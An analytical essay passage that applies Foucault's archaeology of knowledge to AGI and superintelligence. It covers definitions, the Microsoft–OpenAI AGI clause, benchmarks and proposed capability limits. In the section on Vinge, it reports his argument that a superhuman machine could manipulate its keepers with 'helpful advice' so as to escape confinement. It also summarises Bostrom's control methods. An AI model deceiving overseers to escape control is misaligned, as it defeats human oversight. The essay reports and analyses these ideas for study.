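The central idea is the point of diffraction, a place in a discourse where speakers face options that they cannot combine in one line of argument without contradiction. These options arise from the same rules and under the same conditions, so none is simply a mistake or a leftover from another period. Each can also be the starting point for a system of further objects, concepts and statements.

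The dispute over value between the Physiocrats and their opponents is such a case. Foucault called the opponents Utilitarists, who included the philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac and the economists Ferdinando Galiani and Jean-Joseph-Louis Graslin. The label does not refer to Jeremy Bentham's later moral philosophy. The 1969 book gives the dispute only a few lines, but Foucault had explained it at length in *The Order of Things*. Both sides faced a circular problem. Something has value only if its owner can exchange it, so food that I grow and eat myself has none. But people agree to an exchange only if they already value what the other person has.

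The Physiocrats started from what people give in an exchange. Fruit becomes wealth only when my tree bears more than I can eat and somebody else is hungry, so they asked where the surplus comes from. They answered that it comes from the land, which alone yields more than is put into it, since a farmer who sows a grain reaps an ear and pays no wages for nature's part in the work. Trade adds no surplus, because traders exchange equal values and have to pay for transport out of the goods. Nor does manufacturing, because competition forces prices down until they cover little more than the materials and the worker's keep, so an artisan consumes as much as he adds. The Physiocrats therefore wanted higher farm prices, taxes on ground rent alone, an end to monopolies and heavy investment in the land.

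The Utilitarists started from what people receive. If one man has more wheat than he needs and another has too much wine, each surplus is useless to its owner but useful to the other man, so the exchange creates value. Even a diamond can be traded for food if somebody wants to wear it. On this view, work that helps goods satisfy more needs adds value, and wages come out of that increase, whereas the Physiocrats saw wages as a deduction from what nature had provided.

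Foucault found that the Physiocrats and the Utilitarists shared the same basic propositions: all wealth comes from the land, value depends on exchange, money represents the wealth in circulation, and circulation should be as simple and complete as possible. The two schools put these propositions in opposite orders, so one counted as a gain what the other counted as a cost. The Physiocrats had to suppose that nature was endlessly fertile, while the Utilitarists had to suppose that its fertility was limited, because otherwise people would not be in need. There is some independent evidence that the schools were close. Both could claim the economist Richard Cantillon as one of their own, and Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot wrote one work faithful to the Physiocrats and another very close to Galiani.

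Krarup thinks such contradictions are the best place to start analysing a discourse, because they can lead a historian to a problem that the speakers share but never state. His model is Louis Althusser, a Marxist philosopher who had taught Foucault. Althusser argued that economists such as Adam Smith and David Ricardo asked about the value of labour as an activity, but answered with the price of labour as something that workers sell. Marx noticed the switch, and Althusser thought it revealed the central problem of classical economics. The circle in the theory of value fits this reading, since an economist could start from either side without seeing the whole circle. But an ingenious historian could probably invent a common problem for almost any two opponents, so the propositions that both schools put forward are better evidence of a shared discourse.

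Foucault accepted that a person's social group can always explain why he chose one system over another. The Physiocrats may simply have spoken for landowners, and the Utilitarists for merchants and entrepreneurs. But Foucault argued that what makes a system thinkable "never resides in the existence of the group". A landowner who wanted a flattering doctrine still needed concepts of rent, value and circulation to build it. Foucault assigned the study of who held which opinion, and in whose interest, to a separate inquiry he called "doxology".

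### Why people take up some options and not others

The rules of a discourse allow more theories than people ever put forward. In 1969 Foucault suggested several things that narrow the choice. First among them are the other discourses of the time. People may use one discourse as a model for another, or define the two against each other. Economists who treated coins as signs, for instance, were working alongside grammarians who had a general theory of signs. Psychiatry and the medicine of the body were hardly distinct before the end of the eighteenth century, but from then on each helped to mark the limits of the other. Webb adds that this is why an old discourse can revive. When the discourses around it change, people can do new things with it, which is different from uncovering a message that was there all along.

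The practical function of a discourse matters too. Teachers used general grammar in their lessons, while theories of wealth played a part in government decisions and in the everyday business of early capitalism. Another factor is who may use the discourse, which for Foucault included the right to speak, the ability to understand, access to what others have already said and the power to turn the discourse into decisions. He held that economic discourse had never been open to everyone in bourgeois societies since the sixteenth century. His last factor is desire, since people may find fantasies or forbidden satisfactions in talk about wealth, madness or death. He gave no worked example of this, and it is the vaguest of his suggestions.

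In 1966 Foucault left interests to doxology, where they explained who joined which school. In 1969 he called function, appropriation and desire "formative elements" of a discourse, because he wanted to avoid the idea that removing the distortions from bourgeois economics would reveal a pure science beneath it. There is some tension between these positions. If the people who controlled economic discourse helped to form it, their interests explain more than who joined which school. The positions are compatible if interests only select among options that the rules already permit. He probably meant this, though "formative" suggests something stronger.

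The choice of a theory also affects which of the permitted concepts people use and which they ignore. The general rules of economic discourse allowed the concept of a "net product", meaning what the land yields beyond the costs of working it, but Foucault found it only in Physiocratic texts. He thought that all four sets of rules depend on one another. Objects limit the positions open to speakers, these positions limit the concepts, and the concepts limit the theories. For example, because naturalists treated plants and animals as visible surfaces to compare, they had to describe them by a code and could not read them as signs with a hidden meaning. This led them to collect similar observations in a table, where earlier scholars might have written a commentary on an ancient text.

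### Savoir and the four thresholds

Foucault distinguishes between two French words for knowledge. *Connaissance* is what a knower knows about an object. *Savoir* is everything that people can speak of in a discursive practice, along with the positions they can speak from, the ways they can connect new statements with older ones and the uses they can make of what they say. Savoir need not be true, so the discarded diagnosis of homicidal monomania belongs to the savoir of nineteenth-century psychiatry.

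Savoir also extends beyond science. Denis Diderot's philosophical dialogue *D'Alembert's Dream* contains remarks on the development of species that may anticipate later discoveries. It is not a scientific work of natural history, because Diderot did not build his remarks into the system of propositions that naturalists required. But it can belong to the same savoir as the works of Linnaeus and Buffon if a historian finds that it follows the same rules of formation. Novels, regulations and political decisions can belong to a savoir on the same condition.

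Some bodies of savoir give rise to sciences and others do not. Foucault distinguished four thresholds to describe the differences. A discourse crosses the threshold of positivity when a single system for forming its statements comes into operation. It crosses the threshold of epistemologization when people claim, successfully or not, that some of these statements meet standards of verification and coherence, and use them as a model or test for the rest. It crosses the threshold of scientificity when those statements also obey formal rules for constructing propositions. It crosses the threshold of formalization when practitioners can define their own axioms, elements and permitted transformations, and build a formal system from them.

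Psychopathology crossed the first two thresholds at very different times. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries there was no discipline of psychiatry, and doctors dealt with mania and melancholia when they wrote about fevers, the humours or the brain. Yet Foucault found a regular way of speaking about madness in their books, in administrative regulations, in literature and in plans for putting the poor to work. Epistemologization came only in the early nineteenth century, with Pinel, Esquirol and the German doctor Johann Heinroth. Psychiatrists now offered a scientific account of mental illness, which became the model for others who had to deal with the mad. Foucault suspected that disciplines of this kind might never reach the threshold of scientificity.

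Foucault thought that mathematics, by contrast, crossed all four thresholds at once, and that it was perhaps the only discourse to have done so. This is debatable as history, since Babylonian scribes were solving what we would call quadratic equations well over a thousand years before Euclid set out his axioms. Foucault could reply that the scribes' calculations did not yet belong to mathematics as a discursive practice, but then his claim is nearly true by definition.

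Foucault's warning to historians not to use mathematics as a model is more convincing. Mathematicians can usually restate their past in present terms, for example by treating the Greek method of exhaustion, which finds an area by fitting shapes ever more closely inside it, as a naive form of integral calculus. Psychiatrists cannot treat monomania as a special case of a modern diagnosis in the same way. A historian who expects every field to resemble mathematics will look for one founding moment that separates science from everything before it, and will miss the other changes.

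A discourse need not pass through every threshold. Economic discourse reached positivity in the seventeenth century, around the time of mercantilism, and epistemologization around 1700 with Locke and Cantillon. In the nineteenth century, Ricardo's work marked a new form of both. Clinical medicine never became a science in Foucault's sense, because it mixes loosely organised observations with treatments and hospital regulations. Yet doctors in the clinic worked with physiology, chemistry and microbiology, and their practice gave rise to the anatomy of diseased organs. The physiologist Claude Bernard and later Louis Pasteur changed what counted as scientific in the study of the body, but clinical medicine kept its existing rules.

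A discourse is not necessarily an early version of a later science. Natural history left out the study of reflexes and the theory of germs, both precursors of biology. Foucault argued that natural history was so well established that it prevented a unified science of life from forming.

He also thought historians could study a savoir without asking about science, and suggested sexuality, painting and politics as subjects. In politics, they would examine how a way of speaking enters into people's conduct, struggles and decisions, whether or not anyone turns it into a theory.

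## Artificial general intelligence as an object of discourse

AGI suits the kind of study Foucault proposed for politics, because companies have signed contracts about it and defence analysts have planned for it while researchers still disagree about what it is. The surfaces, authorities and grids he described for madness can help show how AGI became something people name, test and bargain over. The result is an illustration rather than an established finding, and it relies on public documents, many of them from organisations with money or a reputation at stake.

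### From an arms race to OpenAI's charter

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud was mainly worried about "assemblers", hypothetical machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Two rival powers with assemblers could double their arsenals so quickly that starting late would be dangerous for either. Gubrud saw advanced AI as another route to the same danger, arguing that people had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. AI that could replace them would remove this limit.

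By AGI, Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. It had to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

The researchers who made the term popular arrived at it independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that this title seemed too controversial, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea.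 Goertzel disliked that term, partly because the philosopher John Searle had given it another meaning and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of a program as good as the chess computer Deep Blue. He liked the link between "general" and the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Someone told him about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

Foucault's method gives little weight to who used a term first. Gubrud and Legg both used "artificial general intelligence", but Gubrud meant what would let a war machine run without soldiers or workers, while Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a name for a research programme. Canguilhem had treated early uses of "reflex" in the same way.

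The name "AGI" spread through a series of AGI conferences and then reached the laboratories. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI had been a subject of research and speculation, and the charter also made it part of the mission of OpenAI, then a non-profit. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI a year later, investors also had a stake in AGI.

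AGI became a matter of public policy at about the same time. In February 2018 a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, published an article by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), *Beyond MAD?*, on the "race" for AGI. That year the Foresight Institute, which had organised the nanotechnology conference where Gubrud planned to present his paper, held a meeting on AGI and the great powers. The white paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) lists authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. The policy research organisation RAND took up the subject in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Gubrud's military theme had returned, but by now several companies were openly trying to build the AGI he had feared.

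### How other AI became narrow

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from existing AI only if people see existing AI as less than general. The researchers who planned the Dartmouth meeting in the 1950s, where AI began as a field, already hoped for machines with human-level intelligence, and they simply called this "AI". By the 2000s, that term was no longer enough. The personal website web3.lu (2013) explains that mainstream research had turned to particular problems, so anyone still pursuing the original goal needed a new word. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also traces the popularity of "AGI" to computer scientists frustrated with a narrowing field.

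A chess engine, a speech recogniser and a spam filter have little in common technically. They became a single kind of thing, "narrow AI", when people grouped them by their lack of generality. Goertzel described narrow AI as showing specific intelligent behaviours in specific contexts, whereas a general system would adapt when its goals or circumstances changed and carry knowledge from one context to another.

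Policy writers then applied the contrast to law. The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023) argues that governments, the OECD and UNESCO have principles for "artificial narrow intelligence" but have paid little attention to AGI, and Glenn made the same criticism in a submission to the United Nations. Yet the OECD's 2019 principles refer to AI systems without distinguishing narrow from general. They became rules for narrow AI only when someone contrasted them with the AGI they supposedly left out.

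Language models make this contrast harder to draw, because a single model can now do many things. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that such a model can write poetry, summarise law and debug programs, often as well as a competent person. Kriuk nevertheless calls it "broader narrow intelligence", because people still have to fix its structure and choose its settings. On this usage, a system can still be narrow however many tasks it can do. By contrast, the prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report.

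### Who could declare AGI

The leading laboratories each offer a definition of AGI. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare OpenAI's with two others. Google DeepMind defines AGI as at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, refers to human performance at all tasks. None of the three definitions specifies whether the human is the best at each task, average, or picked at random. Fletcher and Khan regard such definitions as political instruments, because each directs attention to what its company does well.

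On Webb's account, a body is an authority if other people accept its decisions and act on them. A decision about AGI under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have had unusually clear consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse, so the two companies needed a definition they could apply in a dispute.

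The charter's definition was too vague for that. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported another definition, from an undisclosed agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had made the previous year. Under this agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a figure, somebody would have had to judge whether the systems could earn that much, since the definition didn't require them to have earned it already. Microsoft had reason to want a late date for AGI, while OpenAI could gain from an early one.

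OpenAI originally said that its board would determine when it had attained AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified it. Microsoft would lose its rights to confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI, so it now had less to lose from a declaration.

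Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the procedure for certifying it still stood, but they dropped both two months later. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 27 April, gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. Under the published terms as of late 2026, nobody has to certify AGI, and neither company gains or loses rights if someone declares it.

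In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports that Brockman, at a briefing on the new model GPT-6 Astra, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then welcomed his listeners to "the AGI era". Siegler thought the term had become marketing. In *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, Abdullahi (2026) noted that Astra's results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for economic work, although the company's charter defines AGI by such work. Three days after the launch, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) that an OpenAI executive put progress towards AGI at 80% and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. Within a week, people at OpenAI had described AGI both as an era that had begun and as a goal they had not yet reached.

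### Ways of grading machines

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sorted definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices behind them. Some definitions require a body. Several include a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Some require the machine to think as people do, while others consider only results. Most benchmark makers examine one system at a time, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity. Many writers treat intelligence as skill in reaching any goal, and so leave out the ability to judge which goals are worth having. The remaining choices concern economic value, generality, measurability, task selection, and whether to borrow the *g* factor from psychology.

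Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these choices are never purely technical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because people use the word to evaluate as well as to describe. Their convincing examples show that even writers who want only a neutral common language favour some goals over others. But people who choose a test because of their values may still find that a machine fails it.

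*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems into a literal grid by how well they perform and whether they do so on a narrow or a wide range of non-physical tasks. This grid replaces the question of whether a machine is AGI with the question of how far along it is. It has five levels of performance above "no AI": emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an expert one reaches the 90th percentile.

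In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead set the standard for AGI at the range and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from many studies of human test results. The list has ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and memory, and each contributes up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were weakest at storing new long-term memories. How close to AGI these scores place a model depends on the decision to weight the ten abilities equally. Someone who thought that lasting memory was essential for almost any job would not regard GPT-5 as more than halfway to AGI.

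Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists mean something else by "general intelligence". They use the term for the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, not for the number of things a person can do. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The method starts from the table of correlations between the tests and finds the single weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_K are the eigenvalues of the correlation table for K tests, in descending order, the share captured by that sum is

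ρ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)

The first principal component would account for 20% of the variance across five unrelated tests and 100% across five perfectly correlated ones. For 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found λ₁ = 4.50 out of a total of 5, or 90%, while batteries of human tests typically give 40–60%. By this measure, language models are already more general than people. On four benchmarks, however, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when laboratories began to specialise models in reasoning. The fall rests on only four models, too few to establish a trend. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations however the models work. Generality in this borrowed sense is a property of a population of models, so no laboratory could build a single machine that had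 it.

Other definitions judge machines by the work they can do. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Suleyman suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which he would recognise when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without employers noticing that they were AI. Such tests are easier to relate to everyday life than a psychologist's list, but their standard changes as machines improve. If machines make a kind of work cheap, it may no longer count as part of "most economically valuable work" just because they have mastered it.

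Forecasts depend heavily on which of these definitions people have in mind. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a fixed definition, rewording the question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Language models drafted most of the report's text, but Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised it, and only they could speak for RAND.

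The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmarks instead test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The foundation's founder, François Chollet, has argued since 2019 that this efficiency is intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill at a known task with enough training data. In the latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores have risen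 sharply since March on both set-ups, but Astra beats Fable 5.2 only if its adapted run counts.

### One machine on several grids

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example of how the grids of specification apply to a single system. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and sued it in 2024, had a legal reason to call the model AGI, since Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that his filings claim GPT-4 and two of its successors had achieved a form of AGI. The first complaint cited test results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar examination.

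Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT, which by then could run on GPT-4, as "emerging AGI", the lowest of their general levels. They also judged language models competent at a few narrow tasks, such as writing short essays. Krakauer takes them to mean that such models are competent narrow AI and have reached no level of AGI, so readers can disagree about the result even when they use the same grid. GPT-4 was about a quarter of the way to AGI on the psychometric definition. It also fell well short of the charter's definition, since it mostly answered questions and could do few jobs on its own. Under the reported contract, it would have counted as AGI only if someone could show that it was able to earn about $100 billion.

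Musk's lawyers and Hendrycks could agree on every fact about what GPT-4 did, including that it passed the bar examination and learned nothing lasting from its conversations. They would still disagree about whether it was AGI, because an examination result is strong evidence in Musk's grid but bears on only some of the ten abilities in Hendrycks's.

### What the relations add

Foucault found his own list of surfaces, authorities and grids inadequate until he could say how they were related. Similarly, a list of the laboratories, testers, investors and planners involved with AGI does not explain how an amount of profit could have served as a definition of intelligence. It could do so because investors had accepted a limit on their returns, and the companies used this limit to mark the point at which a machine would be too capable to license. The companies related a sum of money to a level of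 ability, much as lawyers and doctors had related degrees of responsibility to types of character.

Laboratories and benchmark makers also share the decision about whether a model counts as AGI, much as judges and psychiatrists shared decisions. The ARC Prize Foundation can verify a model's score on its test, but it cannot make OpenAI call that model AGI or stop it from doing so. OpenAI chooses whether to use the term, but it needs outside scores if it wants sceptics to listen. When models master a test, benchmark makers write a harder one, which gives the laboratories a new target. People can therefore keep arguing about whether AGI has arrived, however many tests models pass.

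The end of the contract clause allows a rough check on the idea that relations matter more than the list. The companies and most of the definitions were the same in November 2025 and September 2026. In November 2025, a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI would have gone to a panel of experts, with payments and rights depending on the answer. By September 2026, Brockman, its president, could announce an AGI era at a press briefing without anyone having to verify it. In Foucault's terms, the same sentence had become a different statement. The check is weak, since Astra was also a much stronger model than anything OpenAI offered in 2025, and Brockman might have spoken as he did anyway, because talk of AGI can attract customers and investment with or without a clause. People also kept discussing AGI after the clause ended, so the contract can have formed only one version of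 the object.

A more lasting relation connects the grading of people with the grading of machines. Long before anyone spoke of AGI, schools had examined people, employers had priced their work, psychologists had scored their abilities and armies had assigned them to posts. Gubrud, OpenAI, Morris and Hendrycks all took standards from these practices and applied them to machines. This is why a bar exam could become evidence in a dispute about a software licence. It also helps to explain how AGI can refer to machines as different as one that could replace a general staff, one that could earn $100 billion and one that could match an educated adult on ten abilities. In each case, people compare the machine with a human being who could already do the job or sit the test.

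Researchers have not always defined general intelligence by comparison with people. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, which an animal might also do. But Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, where the standard is a percentile of skilled adults. He and Hutter had been writing a mathematical theory, while Morris and her colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models and assessing their risks. Perhaps Legg changed his mind, or wanted something easier to measure. Anyone who hopes to guide companies and governments may also have to describe machines in terms that those institutions already use for people.

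## Superintelligence and existential risk as objects of discourse

Writers on AGI can point to people who already do the same jobs or take the same tests. No superintelligence exists yet, and no existential catastrophe has happened, so writers had to form superintelligence and existential risk as objects from arguments about the future. A handful of texts show how they did this.

### Good's machine and Vinge's event

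In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Eight years later the British statistician Irving John Good described how this might happen. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he argued that people could set a sufficiently capable machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

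*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. With this definition, people could work out what would follow from the first such machine before anyone knew how to build it. The argument has a gap, however, because even if the first machine is better than people at design, each of its successors may improve on the last by less.

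Good began his paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early, in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes dropped this condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation from Good just before it, although the institute exists to study how to keep such machines under control. The shortened version is arguably a different statement in Foucault's sense, because the cut turns a conditional promise into an unconditional prediction.

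Good also found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. In a magazine article, the journalist Darrach (1970) quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one with "incalculable" powers some months later. Minsky reportedly disputed the quotation. Darrach at first smiled at himself, as if he had fallen for a clever piece of science fiction, and then checked the forecast with other researchers. As with the golden mountain, he first had to decide whether Minsky's machine belonged to a story or to the real world.

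In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) presented superhuman intelligence as an event with a date. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Once there was a date, people could look for signs that the event was approaching, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. They could also look for signs that it was not, and Vinge suggested that in that case improvements in hardware would level off.

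Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway process but avoided its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also divided the object into "weakly superhuman" minds, which work like ours but much faster, and "strongly superhuman" minds, which differ in kind. In his example, a dog's mind running at enormous speed would not reach human insights even after a thousand years.

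Vinge argued that people could not confine even the weak kind. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to compose "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because strict rules would make it less able and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. He also thought it pointless to forbid such machines by law, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

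### Bostrom's set of problems

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made its subject something researchers could divide up and work on. Brundage (2015), who reviewed it in the journal *Futures*, judged it more rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature, which included journalistic books.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One is faster than a human mind, another consists of many minds working together, and the third is better in quality. The first and last are close to Vinge's weak and strong kinds. Bostrom also restated Good's explosion as a relation between quantities. If *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* the design effort that goes into improving it, and *R* the difficulty of making further improvements, then

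d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

People supply the effort at first, but the system later supplies most of it, so *O* grows with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and the difficulty, *R*, stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, growth is steady and there is no explosion. The formula does not determine which will happen, and nobody has a unit for *I*. But two people who disagree about an explosion can use it to trace their disagreement to how *R* changes.

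Bostrom treated control in a similar way. He separated methods that limit what a system can do, such as confinement, from methods that shape its goals. Vinge had mentioned both only to dismiss them, but Bostrom's readers could specialise in one, test it and report that it failed under certain conditions. In Foucault's terms, writers on superintelligence were approaching the threshold of epistemologization, although they still had no superintelligence to test their claims on.

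### From a forecast to a limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. They evidently did not share Vinge's view that a ban was futile. But somebody would have to decide which machines the ban covered, and the statement, at a few dozen words, was too short to settle that.

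The definition of superintelligence was also changing. Tiwari (2026) reported in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* that OpenAI had described superintelligence, in a policy report that April, as able to outperform the smartest people even when they use AI. Under this definition, the standard rises whenever AI tools improve.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a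 perfectly aligned system, meaning one with the aims its makers intended, if it was far beyond their understanding.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. It is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. The model reads a text it has never seen and gives a probability *p* to each word fragment that actually comes next. The loss over *N* fragments is the average

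*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) / *N*

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always predicted the next fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, as though the model had gone from hesitating between 2.7 equally likely fragments to hesitating between 2.1.

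That change looks small for such a large difference in ability, but the measure has been moving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one of several measures.

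Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

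| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four by loss, but o1 and o3 score higher on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan's second objection was that a laboratory could change its number by adjusting its training or the format of the test. The third was that a cap on loss would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35%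 to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most, though Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

Altman and Brockman wanted to limit AI relative to people, but no level of perplexity obviously corresponds to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next fragment of a text less well than even quite small language models. By this measure machines became superhuman years ago, when they could do very little else better than an expert. Pachocki's limits would have to be interpreted using other evidence, such as what models at a given loss have been able to do.

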